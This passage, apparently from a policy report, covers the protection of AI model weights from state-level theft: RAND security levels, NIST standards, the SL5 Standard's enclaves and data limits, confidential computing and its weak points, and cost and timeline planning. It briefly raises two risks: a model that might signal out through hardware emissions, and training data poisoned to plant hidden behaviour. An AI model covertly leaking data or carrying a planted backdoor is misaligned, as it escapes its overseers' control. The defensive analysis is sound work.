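Testers also can't try attacks they have never heard of, and RAND expects states to have methods that nobody else will discover for years. Testers can partly get around this by assuming that an unknown method has already worked. Giving them an employee's login shows what an intruder could do next, regardless of how they got in. A cap on outgoing data also helps against unknown methods.

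Another answer is to use several layers of defense, but this works only if the layers fail independently. If four independent layers each had a 10% chance of failing, all four would fail together 0.01% of the time. But if a hidden flaw in the controllers that manage every server had a 1% chance of defeating all four at once, the overall risk would be about 1%, or roughly 100 times as high. A company that only counts its layers could miss this, so an assessor also has to look for equipment, software and staff that the layers share.

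### How a level becomes an auditable standard

RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard and are meant to inform a security team's judgement. An auditor needs more exact instructions, including which machines to inspect and what counts as proof. Much of this already exists in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls for areas such as access, staff and incident response. Its companion, SP 800-53B, sets low, moderate and high baselines of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or catastrophic harm, respectively. Another companion, SP 800-53A, lists what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test.

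The catalogue has to work for any kind of organisation, so many of its controls are general or leave a figure blank. A control overlay adapts them to one kind of system. For example, one control in the catalogue requires that users get only the access they need. An overlay for model weights could add that at most 20 people may have permission to copy the weights, and that a manager must review the list of those people every month. An assessor could then compare the list with the permissions set on the servers to determine whether the company passes or fails.

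SL3 is the level where existing standards would help most. Its benchmark includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, which American contractors follow when handling sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND also expected to add the top level of a Defense Department certification scheme once the department finished defining it. An auditor could already check the SP 800-171 measures, but that wouldn't cover all of SL3, because these standards don't set out how researchers may interact with a model's weights.

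NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI systems in August 2025. It followed with an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications instead of generating text or images, in January 2026. NIST (2026) assumes there that the organisation has already adopted the moderate baseline. That baseline may suit a shop's sales forecasts, but it would be a low starting point for weights whose theft could endanger the public. NIST plans separate sets of controls for different kinds of AI, so a later overlay could start higher.

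### What NIST's data-centre draft adds

NIST's draft SP 800-239, in which Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, is an early step towards a standard for such sites. For supercomputers, NIST first wrote a threat analysis and then an overlay, which is a tailored set of security controls. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on both documents. Their draft corresponds to the threat analysis, so it contains recommendations but no test that a company could formally pass or fail. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

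Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices. One problem they identify is that a traditional audit records the state of a system on one day, while an AI data centre's models, data and software change constantly. They therefore want automatic records every time data moves, detailed enough to trace a piece of data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. Keeping these records must not slow down the computing.

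Attacks are harder to detect in the largest data centres, where hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, because monitoring software has to distinguish signs of an attack from many ordinary faults. When customers share a chip, the next customer may be able to read data left in its memory. When a developer trains one model across several sites, attackers may also try to intercept the traffic between them.

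The draft recommends checking every user, device and program each time it requests access, even inside the network. It also recommends hardware that verifies software before running it, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service. These measures overlap with RAND's higher levels, but Guo and Tomlinson don't say which class of attacker they would stop, so a company could adopt them all and still not know its security level.

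The draft leaves areas such as buildings, staff and suppliers to a separate effort, but 15 of RAND's 38 attack methods involve physical access, suppliers or human agents. A standard for the computing environment alone would therefore not be enough to certify a site at any of RAND's higher levels.

### Six gaps in existing standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examines how well widely used security standards fit AI training. The standards include SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the international ISO/IEC 27001. FAI considers many of their controls essential, but concludes that the standards were written with other kinds of data centre in mind.

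| Area | Where existing standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Internal traffic | They focus on data entering and leaving the site. In training, huge volumes pass between chips inside it, often with no point at which to inspect them. |
| Management systems | An intruder who controls the software and controllers that run the servers could spread across the whole cluster. |
| Hardware and firmware | A few suppliers dominate the market, so buyers have little power to demand better security. |
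| Checkpoints | Developers save these copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. A thief could take one, and the standards say too little about guarding them. |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time. |
| Physical security | Outside classified sites, standards rarely deal adequately with stray electronic signals that a spy could pick up. |

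FAI recommends an overlay on the high baseline of SP 800-53B, which is stricter than the moderate baseline in NIST's predictive-AI outline. In the meantime, it wants developers to guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems. It also wants a common set of names for AI security incidents, such as weight theft and sabotage of a training run. Without one, two companies might record the same kind of incident under different names, and an auditor would struggle to compare their records.

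The think tank studied only data centres that train leading models and have a single owner and user. A model in public use is exposed in other ways, because its weights sit on machines that answer requests from the public. Guo and Tomlinson also cover those machines and shared data centres, so an overlay would need to draw on both studies.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

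Rosen gave a similar assessment under her own name. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes her telling the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If so, they may be able to stop many criminal groups but shouldn't expect to stop a capable state. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

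It isn't clear how far below SL3 "just below" is. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a strict assessor would give SL2 to a company that lacked a single SL3 control, whether the gap was minor, such as an incomplete risk register, or serious, such as letting too many people copy the weights. RAND is more flexible and accepts that a company may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. The basis for the published rating is also unclear. It could be a comparison with RAND's list, tests of the companies' defences or a general judgement.

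Anthropic's own account supports a low rating. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. This is better evidence than an anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. The vulnerability to state hackers suggests that Anthropic was below SL4, and it may also have been below SL3, since RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

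A version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, made an exception for "sophisticated" insiders. It applied the term to insiders who had persistent access to systems that process weights, or who could request temporary access. Those are some of the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND makes no such exception at SL3, so a company could meet its own policy on insiders and still miss RAND's goal.

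Anthropic added that it was investing in stronger safeguards and didn't believe any leading developer had yet reached the necessary level. Anthropic knows much less about its competitors' security than about its own, and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal. There is less public evidence about OpenAI, whose reported rating comes mainly from Rosen and the two unnamed people.

### How far can anyone check these ratings?

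Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more to examine than a single rating does. They cover the company's security controls and its models' abilities, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed how much alarming information the company chose to disclose, assuming it hadn't left out the worst.

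An honest company can also be wrong about its own security. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a filter meant to block dangerous biological requests had been missing from some contractors' conversations for eleven months without the company noticing, so it had to correct a risk estimate in its previous report. The filter was a safeguard against misuse, not a protection for weights, but a company could overlook a gap in its weight security in the same way.

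The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another incident from the August report. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, so an assessor would want to know how Anthropic had checked these firms. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic had failed to reach SL3, because nobody took any weights.

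A company could make its rating easier to check without showing thieves how its defences work. It could publish the date of the assessment, who carried it out, how long the testers had and what access they started with. It could also say which parts of its work the rating covers. RAND considers training, research, internal use, the public service and copies of the model on customers' premises, and a company might protect some of these much better than others.

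The details would have to remain secret, and SL4 requires companies to treat important parts of their weight security as sensitive. Independent assessors could inspect them in private and publish only the result. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they can assess models' capabilities and safety measures. To check a security level, evaluators would also need permission to try to steal the weights.

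## What would a data centre built to resist a state look like?

Two designs published in 2026 aim at SL5, the level at which a developer could plausibly claim to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is for a company that develops and trains models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that only runs finished models. Both designs isolate the machines that hold the weights and tightly control what goes in or out. They differ mainly in how much work people can do inside.

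### A network with vaults inside it

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, with 43 controls in ten families such as access control, staff and supply chain. It covers only measures that a company must start on years before it needs them, so a company could adopt all 43 controls and still fall well short of SL5.

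The design has an outer zone and an inner one. The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers write code and run experiments there. It can span several buildings, including city offices, if they meet the same physical rules. The inner zone consists of one or more Weight Enclaves, which contain every machine that works directly with the protected weights. Training, inference and studies of a model's inner workings happen in an enclave.

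An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively there. A researcher with a new training method would write the code in the outer zone, try it on a less sensitive model, and then submit it for testing and signing. If the protected model designs experiments, it runs inside the enclave while its experiments run on confined machines outside.

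The user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect it to get more value from its models' research than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting its best model off from the public. A company that still depended on customers would have to serve them from somewhere else, probably with a less sensitive model.

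### A physical limit on outgoing data

Hardware at the exit of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so an intruder who takes over the enclave's software can't raise the limit. The design depends on the weights being far larger than anything the company needs to send out.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, but the copying-time formula gives an idea of how tight it might be. Suppose the model takes up two terabytes, a thief can compress it 14-fold, and the company wants a full copy to take at least a year to leak. The enclave could then send out about 4.5 kilobytes per second, or roughly 1,100 tokens of English text at about four bytes each. If each running copy of the model wrote 50 tokens per second, 22 copies would use up almost the whole allowance. A company that wanted thousands of copies working as researchers would far exceed it.

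The standard suggests several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The company could remove the model's reasoning steps or combine results before sending them out. The model could send out only the plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to carry it out. The company could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but each extra program gives an intruder something else to attack.

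Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. For transfers above the limit, staff have to carry encrypted drives from one to the other.

### Encryption and shielding

Data travelling between buildings passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other should still protect the data. The SL5 Standard also requires hardened, alarmed casings for cables carrying enclave traffic out of the protected area, even if the traffic is encrypted. American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence require such casings only for unencrypted traffic. Even with these protections, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any long-distance link can be safe from a state.

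The buildings follow many of the same American rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

The walls also have to block stray signals. Computers give off faint radio waves and draw varying amounts of power as they work, and a spy with the right equipment may be able to recover data from either. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include metal shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from protected rooms.

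Racks of machines that process the weights get their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. The extra layer is there partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. The task force hasn't decided whether racks in an already shielded room need the full 100 decibels.

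### Staff, suppliers and incoming data

Every job gets a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. All staff fill in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also report their travel. SenL-5 staff face restrictions after they leave the company.

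Only SenL-5 staff may enter protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights. These rules partly make up for the limits of private background checks, which can use only the records a company may lawfully see. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help.

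Suppliers must pass similar security duties on to their subcontractors. The company inspects critical parts, for instance with X-rays, and tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the rest of the server can't read a chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

Training data can also carry an attack, because somebody could plant text online that teaches a model a hidden behaviour. Isolating the network doesn't help, because the company brings the data in deliberately. Under the standard, all outside data therefore stays in a separate staging area while software screens it and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

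### RAND's building for finished models

RAND's secure inference data centre would avoid many of these difficulties by protecting only inference. It would have fixed software, few connections and strict limits on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by Comer of RAND and the security consultant Young (2026), explains how they arrived at similar choices. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data centre had to perform, and removed every feature it could do without. The resulting design had no ordinary networking and very few people on site, and its users had to tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

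RAND divides its system into separate sections, called partitions, with narrow connections between them. For example, the machine that reads incoming requests doesn't need the weights, so an intruder who takes it over shouldn't be able to reach them.

A data diode is a hardware link that can carry data only one way. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The sensor can't emit light, so no software fault or stolen password can make data flow backwards. The sender also never receives confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to add error-correcting information or send the message more than once.

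A service that answers questions needs one diode for requests and another for answers. Data can therefore still get out, but only through the second diode, where the operator can monitor and slow the flow.

RAND would also use formal methods, which means mathematically proving that a component meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires that the exit never pass a message longer than 4,000 characters. A proof covers every possible message, including the one that triggers a fault, which a tester could miss even after trying a million others. But a component could meet that specification and still let the weights out in 4,000-character pieces, so the specification has to address the right danger. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, which may not be true if someone has tampered with it.

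Because proofs take expert labour and engineers may have to redo them when the code changes, they suit small components whose software stays fixed. RAND would apply them to the most critical components and to the rules for passing messages between partitions.

### Following one request

Suppose an emergency official asks the model to compare evacuation routes before a flood. The table shows an example path for the request, combining RAND's main components with measures from the SL5 Standard.

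| Stage | What happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Entry gateway | Checks the official's identity and reduces the request to plain text | Unauthorised users and malicious attachments |
| Incoming diode | Carries the text inwards | Weights leaving through the request line |
| Input checker | Rejects text of the wrong length or format, using formally verified software | Malformed messages designed to exploit a software flaw |
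| Model partition | Unlocks the weights only for chips running approved software, then generates the answer | Administrators or altered software reading the weights |
| Exit checker | Removes the reasoning steps and limits how fast data can leave | Bulk copying of the weights |
| Outgoing diode | Carries the answer outwards | Outsiders sending commands in through the answer line |
| Exit gateway | Delivers the answer to the official's account | Other users reading it |

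An intruder who took over the model partition could still hide a little data in each answer, so the exit needs a rate limit as well as a diode. The barriers also do little against an authorised user who asks for something harmful or collects answers for distillation.

Limiting outgoing data to 4.5 kilobytes per second would hardly affect a single official, since a 1,000-word answer would take under two seconds to send. But if 3,000 people asked for answers of that length at once, the last would wait over an hour. An emergency agency might accept that delay for its most sensitive model, but it would make a public chatbot unworkable.

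### Confidential computing and its weak points

Both designs depend on what happens inside the chips, because a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Confidential computing creates a protected area in a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrators can't read. When the area starts up, the hardware makes a digital fingerprint of the software in it and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key. A separate key server checks the fingerprint against a list of approved software and, if it finds a match, releases the key that decrypts the weights.

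A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two uses for this technology, protecting customers' data and protecting the model. Anthropic separately explains that a confidential inference service still has to handle readable text at some points, such as the server that turns a prompt into tokens. The system therefore has to restrict what software can run at those points.

Running a whole model in an ordinary processor's protected area is slow because, as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains, such processors multiply large tables of numbers far more slowly than a GPU. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore extend the protection to the GPU itself. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report that answers take about 10% to 20% longer with this protection, and that most inference still runs without it.

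These GPUs encrypt data on its way to and from the processor, but the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. Encrypting that memory would slow the GPU too much, because the chip rereads the weights for every token. The chip blocks unauthorised software from reading them, but someone who attached a probe to the hardware might still be able to, and Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also object that a Blackwell GPU relies on the main processor to enforce some of its protections, so an intruder who defeats the processor's security may reach the GPU too. They want AI chips to control access to their own memory.

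An attacker might also combine approved operations that are harmless on their own into a harmful sequence. For example, one operation might copy part of the memory into a temporary store, and another might send that store's contents elsewhere. The chip could refuse any sequence that the company hasn't approved, or engineers could merge many small operations into larger ones that they have checked as a whole. The task force doesn't yet know whether either method would be practical for normal training and inference.

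Cheaper software defences offer weaker protection. Jain and colleagues' system scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, so that a stolen snapshot is hard to piece together. It added very little delay in their tests, but they say it is meant to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. It also fails against an intruder who controls the operating system. Another scheme, ArrowCloak, disguises the weights before passing them to an unprotected GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes how to break it by using mathematical patterns that survive the disguise. Anyone relying on disguise has to be sure it hides every useful pattern, which is difficult because model weights are so regular.

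### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would go further than confidential computing by keeping the weights inside dedicated, tamper-resistant hardware, like the devices that RAND expects at SL5. A processor with confidential computing is still a general-purpose machine, so its safety depends on which programs the owner approves. A module could instead be built without any command for reading out the weights.

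For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, the module eighth and formal verification ninth. Several of the authors work for companies that could profit from some of the recommendations, and one co-founded a firm whose products are closely related to the formal verification project. The paper went through independent review partly for this reason, but the rankings are still expert opinion and don't show that any of these devices will work.

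The module would be hard to build for a large model. The chips read the weights constantly, so they would probably have to sit inside the protected casing along with their memory. A leading model can also need many chips working together, so either the casing would have to enclose a whole rack or the modules would need protected links between them. Cooling and repairs would be difficult too, because every opening for a pipe or a technician could help an attacker.

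### A published scheme and a tested one

Software that controls access to weights can look more finished than it is. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who let customers run a model on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the standard works and what its public tests cover.

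The weights arrive encrypted. When the customer starts the model, their system requests a single-use challenge from a key server. The hardware returns signed evidence that ties the challenge to the software it is running. The key server checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked and the evidence is fresh. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only that running program can open.

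OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, and the software passes them all. But the tests use made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key server and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with a placeholder for the key. Passing the tests therefore shows that the program follows its own rules, but not that the weights would be safe on any particular machine.

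OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, which is better evidence that honest hardware can complete the process. A test of security would need attackers who could open the machine and try to extract its signing key. An attacker who succeeded could sign false evidence, and the key server could not detect it. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are well documented and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

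### Why training is harder to protect

Running a finished model in a locked building is easier than training one there. A finished model's weights and software can stay the same for months, and the requests and answers passing in and out are small. During training, the weights change constantly and researchers revise their code every day. When a run goes wrong, someone may need to examine the weights or try several fixes in quick succession. Those fixes have to be made inside an enclave, where the SL5 Standard requires each change to be tested and signed.

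Isolation also conflicts with how researchers work. *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026) discusses how Anthropic, where Edher works on security, protects its weights even though remote research makes complete isolation impractical. Under the SL5 Standard, researchers could work from an office far from the data centre only if that office met the same physical rules, and they couldn't connect from home.

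Training across several sites is the hardest case because the sites have to keep exchanging gradients, which are corrections to the weights. For a two-terabyte model, a full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so sending one set at 4.5 kilobytes per second would take about 14 years. A limit low enough to stop theft therefore also stops this kind of training.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry the gradients between sites on encrypted drives once a day. If a normal training step takes ten seconds, a single cluster completes 8,640 steps a day, so the sites would need a training method that works with very rare exchanges. They call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules. A company could avoid the problem by training in one very large building, if it could get enough power and chips there.

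Jain and colleagues consider inference riskier than training. Developers usually train on tightly managed clusters, but then keep copies of the finished model on rented machines in many places for long periods, which gives attackers more places to look and more time. Their argument is about where weights are most exposed today, so inference could still be easier to protect in a building designed for it. A developer that secured its training site but kept renting ordinary servers for its customers would leave the same weights exposed.

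### What exists already

RAND says that its inference centre can be built today with proven technologies. RAND (2024) considered SL5 impossible at the time, but the newer claim covers a much narrower task. Proven technologies can still fail when engineers combine them, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next.

| Part | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data diodes, shielded rooms and paired encryption devices | In use, including at military and government sites |
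| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale, but with unencrypted GPU memory |
| AI chips that meet the SL5 Standard | Not yet available |
| Weight Enclaves | Specified in a first draft, with no figure for the data limit |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | Designed, with prototyping recommended |
| Secure weight modules | Proposed |
| Reliable screening of training data | Unsolved research problem |

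Gabriel Kulp, a RAND fellow, is starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. An independent team could try to break into a prototype, which would give better evidence than another review of the design.

### What it costs in speed and staff time

The 10% to 20% delay from confidential computing is one of the few drawbacks with a published figure. Staffing can be estimated from the rules. If a protected room needs two authorised people day and night, that is 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. All of them would need the highest level of vetting. RAND's design would reduce this burden by keeping most people out of the building.

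The effect on research is harder to predict because it depends on how much of the work touches the protected weights. If a fraction f of research time needs direct access, and security makes that work take s times as long, the whole programme takes

1 + f(s − 1)

times as long as before. Suppose security triples the time for work inside the enclave. A company that spends 20% of its research time there would take 40% longer overall, while one that spends half its time there would take twice as long. These figures are only examples, and they assume that everything outside the enclave continues at its old speed.

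That assumption may be too generous. A researcher who waits a day for each piece of code to be approved can do other work in the meantime, but five fixes that depend on each other would still take a working week instead of perhaps an afternoon. Automated testing could shorten the wait. Better tools for experimenting on a model without reading its weights could too, and they would also lower f.

Comer and Young found that they could balance security against users' needs when they considered both from the start. But they were designing a system with fixed software, and a training site can't keep its software fixed. The best way to measure how much the SL5 rules slow research would be to have a research team follow them for a few months on a model that doesn't need them, and compare its progress with that of a similar team working normally.

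## Why must the strongest protection be planned years ahead?

A company can put most ordinary security measures in place within a year of deciding it needs them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes 262 controls against criminal groups and insiders, designed to be introduced gradually over six to 12 months. SL5, the strongest level, would take much longer because it depends on buildings, chips and vetted staff that nobody can obtain at short notice. A company that waits until its models need SL5 may have to run them for years without it.

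### The slowest parts of the work

Long-lead items are the parts of a security programme that a company must start years before it can use them. SL5 has five main ones.

| Item | Why it needs an early start | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and shielded buildings | Builders have to fit the shielding and continuous walls during construction | Years, according to Thiergart and colleagues |
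| AI chips with new security features | The features have to be in the design before it goes to the factory | Years, according to Thiergart and colleagues |
| Trusted supply chain | Suppliers and their subcontractors have to accept new duties, and some parts may need new sources | No figure, but Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole chain to the US |
| Vetted staff | Only people cleared to the highest level may enter protected rooms without an escort | No figure, but Thiergart called US government clearances too slow for the industry |
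| Agreed standards | Architects, chip designers and recruiters need to know the requirements | About a year to reach a first draft |

Most of these durations are vague. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number of months for any item. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years, but that was a deadline, not an estimate of how long the work would take. A company planning a real site would need quotes from builders and chipmakers.

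Standards provide the clearest record of how long this preparation takes. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and published its first draft a year later, in March 2026. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres. NIST's draft SP 800-239, which Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes as a response to that call, appeared a year after the plan and isn't yet a standard that a builder could follow.

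Once a company knows roughly what it needs, it can do much of the remaining work in parallel, such as looking for a site, vetting staff, negotiating with suppliers and talking to chipmakers. Some steps still have to wait for others. For example, a company can't test its chips until they arrive, and it can't open a protected room until it has enough cleared staff to keep two people there at all times.

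### Where the 2028/2029 target comes from

The first version of the SL5 Standard covers only long-lead items, the parts that take longest to prepare, because the task force wants to give companies the option of SL5 without making them adopt it immediately. A company would prepare these in advance and add the rest once it decided to adopt SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that hosts the project, sets a goal of activating SL5 within three to six months of that decision. The published standard gives six months.

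Six months is ambitious because RAND allows up to a year for SL3 alone. A company could probably meet that timeline only if it already had most of the lower-level controls, as well as the buildings, chips and staff.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they don't explain how they chose those years. They cite two forecasts of when companies might fully automate their AI research. OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously.

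Thiergart was already describing the goal as SL5 within three years in May 2025, months before either forecast appeared, so neither can be the original source of the target. She thought then that the effort was "probably about three years late". IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*, a response to the government's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, said AI research might reach the relevant threshold in 2025 and quite likely would in 2026. If the task force had worked only from that forecast, it would have chosen an earlier date, so the target probably also reflects how quickly the task force thinks companies could do the work.

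### Counting back from January 2029

A company can work out the latest date it can safely start by counting back from when it needs protection. The illustrative schedule below assumes 18 months to set the standard and design the site, then 24 months to build.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Start setting the standard and designing the site |
| January 2027 | Start building |
| January 2029 | Protection is ready |

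The task force started in March 2025, but its first draft had no figure for the limit on data leaving an enclave. A company that started from nothing in January 2027 and took the same steps in the same order would finish in July 2030. To finish by January 2029, it would have to do all the design work during construction. It could safely buy land and arrange power before settling the details, but if it also built walls that early, it might have to tear them out.

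Chips could require an even earlier start. Suppose a chipmaker needed 36 months to design and deliver a suitable chip after the standard was ready. Construction could happen during those 36 months, so the whole project would take 18 + 36 = 54 months, and the company would have had to start in July 2024. Building faster wouldn't help, because the finished site would still lack chips. A planner therefore needs to find the slowest chain of steps and shorten that first.

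### Build it in now or add it later?

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on input from 21 security experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. But a company that builds it in may pay for protection it never needs. A simple rule compares the two risks. Building security in pays when

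c < pR

where c is the extra cost of building it in, R is the cost of adding it later, and p is the probability that the company will need it. If c is $0.5 billion, R is $2 billion and p is 0.4, waiting has an expected cost of 0.4 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion. Building it in costs $0.3 billion less. With the same costs, it pays whenever p is above 25%.

R has to include the computing time lost during the work. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that could each earn $2 an hour. Closing it for six months would lose the company about $880 million, on top of construction costs. Some features might be impossible to add later. For example, if a chip can't protect its own memory from the rest of the server, the company may have to replace the chip.

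The rule's most serious omission is the chance that somebody steals the weights before the company has finished adding the protection. Let q be the probability of such a theft if the company needs protection and doesn't have it, and L the resulting loss. Assuming, generously, that built-in security would certainly prevent the theft, the rule becomes

c < p(R + qL)

If q is 0.1 and L is $10 billion, the expected cost of waiting rises from $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion (0.4 × $3 billion). Building security in now then costs less than waiting, on average, whenever p is above about 17%.

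However, the company may not bear the whole loss. Suppose p is only 0.2, and the company would bear a fifth of the $10 billion loss while the public bore the rest. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $0.44 billion to the company, but $0.6 billion to the company and the public combined. Building security in would cost $0.5 billion, so the company would save money by waiting even though building it in would be better overall. IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security for this reason.

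The rule also ignores when the money is spent. A company would pay for later work out of future income, which makes waiting more attractive. Strict security may slow research from the day a company starts using it, but the company can install shielding or better chips without immediately adopting every working restriction that SL5 requires.

The company could also build only part of the protection now. Suppose it spent $0.1 billion on the parts that are hardest to add later, and this cut the cost of finishing the job from $2 billion to $0.8 billion. Its expected cost would be 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = $0.42 billion, less than either building everything now or waiting. The task force's plan follows similar reasoning, but the actual saving would depend on how much later work the early spending avoided.

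### Why suppliers wait for firm orders

Even a company that wants to prepare early may find that nobody sells what it needs. A chipmaker has to pay to design a new security feature before it can sell any chips with it. Suppose the design work costs $200 million and buyers would pay $500 extra per chip. The chipmaker would have to sell 400,000 chips to break even. An order for 50,000 from one cautious developer wouldn't be enough, and if other developers wanted slightly different features, their orders wouldn't count towards the total.

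A published benchmark can help by getting buyers to ask for the same security measures. FAI points out that developers and data-centre operators currently either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. With a shared benchmark, a supplier could sell one design to many buyers, and a data-centre operator could prove the value of its extra spending to investors, insurers and customers.

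Suppliers also have reason to watch voluntary government standards. Mondaq notes that government contractors must now follow NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and that the data-centre draft could enter contracts in the same way. Slides from a 2024 NIST workshop on chip security suggested that measurable trust scores could guide government purchases.

A benchmark still doesn't guarantee that anybody will buy. Developers may wait for suitable chips before committing to SL5, while chipmakers wait for that commitment before designing the chips. A signed order is therefore much stronger evidence of demand than a published document. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because customers can't influence the design afterwards.

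Commercial demand may produce some of the features anyway. VentureBeat cites research in which 18% of organisations already used confidential computing in their normal operations and 57% were piloting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, helped conduct the research. SL5 requires encrypted links between chips, and Nvidia has introduced encryption across whole racks in its Rubin generation. But most of these customers probably want to protect their data from a cloud provider or another customer. Few would pay extra for a chip that could resist a foreign agency with physical access to it.

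### Nevo's proposed sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, has proposed a national programme to break this deadlock. Nevo argues that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years from being able to do it. The programme would last two to three years, with the White House coordinating the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. Like the task force, Nevo wants to make SL5 available without requiring companies to use it immediately.

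The data centre would come in three steps:

1. Government agencies would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. They would check whether existing sites could be converted and work out construction requirements, legal powers and how to run the centre.
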